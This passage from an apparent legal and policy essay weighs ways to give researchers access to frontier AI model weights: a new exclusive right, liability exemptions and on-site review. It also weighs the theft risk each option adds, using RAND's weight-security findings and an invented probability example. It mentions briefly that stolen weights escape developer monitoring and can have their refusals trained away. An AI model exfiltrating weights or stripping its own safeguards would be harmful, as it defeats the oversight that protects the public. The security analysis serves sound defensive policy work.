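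Such a right could fill a gap. Copyright may not cover weights, as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) also argues, and trade secret law protects them only while they stay secret. With an exclusive right that survived a leak, a developer could sue a company that found the weights online and built a product on them, even if the company had no part in the theft.

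The bargain would be on firmer legal ground than a duty imposed alone. A developer that disliked the conditions could decline the right and keep its secret, so it could hardly claim that the state had taken anything. Monsanto was in roughly this position after 1978. The *Valancourt* decision also suggests that the benefit must be new. Sousa e Silva has suggested that the EU's existing database right might cover weights. If a European court agreed, EU legislators would have less to offer.

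Developers may still prefer secrecy. A frontier model may lead its rivals for only a few months, so a ten-year right is worth less than it sounds. The right would also be little use against a foreign intelligence service, which is unlikely to appear in court. In 1984 the US Congress created a similar ten-year right in the layout of computer chips for companies that registered their designs. Companies have rarely sued under it, partly because changes in technology soon made chips harder to copy.

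The right would probably appeal most to companies that publish their weights and want to stop competitors from making money with them. Researchers can already download those models, so the bargain could attract the developers whose cooperation researchers need least, while the most secretive developers keep their models closed.

Legislators could offer a more valuable benefit, such as protection from some injury claims, which the original version of California's SB 813 proposed for certified models. They could also require a licence to sell the most dangerous models and make access a condition of getting one. Monsanto had to register its pesticides before it could sell them, and the Supreme Court accepted that. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a comparable benefit. "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a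 healthy snack," wrote Chief Justice John Roberts. A model that can write attacks on web browsers is more like a pesticide than a raisin, though its developer would presumably dispute the comparison.

A new right would also have drawbacks for the public, because it would give developers another claim against people who copy or modify weights, including some researchers. Without an exception for research, the law creating the right could prohibit some of the scrutiny it was intended to increase.

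### What a thief could do with the weights

According to *Certified Safe* (2024), getting full access to a model's weights is functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who stole the weights could run the model on private machines, where the developer couldn't monitor its use or cut off access, and could train away its refusals.

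The best-known public assessment of the defences is the research organisation RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. It described 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribing employees and exploiting unknown software flaws, and set out five levels of security. According to the summary in *Certified Safe*, the report found that current practice was not good enough and that even large investments might not stop the most capable states.

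Developers have strengthened their security since then. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights, but it did not claim that it could stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defences, so outsiders can't easily tell how much security has improved. Attackers' tools have improved too, although defenders can also use models such as Anthropic's Mythos. It would be unwise to assume that the RAND assessment is obsolete.

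Access for outsiders should therefore add as little risk as possible, but the amount it adds depends heavily on the form of access. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 employees can reach the weights, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance in a given year of leaking them or letting a thief in. If all the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 9.5%. Adding 20 visiting researchers who are each ten times as risky as an employee raises it to about 11.3%. Sending copies of the weights to 20 university laboratories instead, each with a 2% chance of a break-in that year, raises it to about 40%.

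The real figures are unknown, and the risks aren't fully independent, because the same attack might work on several laboratories. But the example shows why the number of people who can examine a model matters less than the number of places that hold a copy. A single custodian could still be dangerous if it held weights from several leading developers, since a thief would only have to break into one building.

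On-site review can make a visiting researcher much less risky than the example assumes. She can run tests and read the results without permission to copy the weights, which are far too large to write down in her notes. The developer can limit how much data leaves the room and record everything she does.

However, some secrets are small enough for a researcher to remember, such as a new training method or a description of the architecture, and a competitor might value either almost as much as the weights. Anthropic withheld its model architecture from METR even when it granted the evaluator employee-level access. The code that a researcher brings to run on the model could also carry an attack, perhaps without her knowledge, and someone must check the results of every experiment for hidden data. These precautions take staff time, which gives developers a legitimate reason to want fewer visitors,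 though they can also use it as an excuse.

An exemption from liability avoids these problems because researchers use the access that customers already have, and no one else receives the weights. Someone seeking to distil the model could still pose as a researcher. An exemption that let researchers publish trade secrets could also prompt a takings claim, so legislators would have to protect findings about a model's behaviour without permitting the release of its weights.

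The size of this advantage depends on the alternative. An exemption is clearly safer than sending out copies or creating a custodian. It is probably only slightly safer than well-run on-site review, because the weights stay where they were in both cases. When research needs only an ordinary account, there is no reason to take even a small extra risk. When a researcher has to examine activations or fine-tune the model, an exemption is safer mainly because it does not let her do the work.
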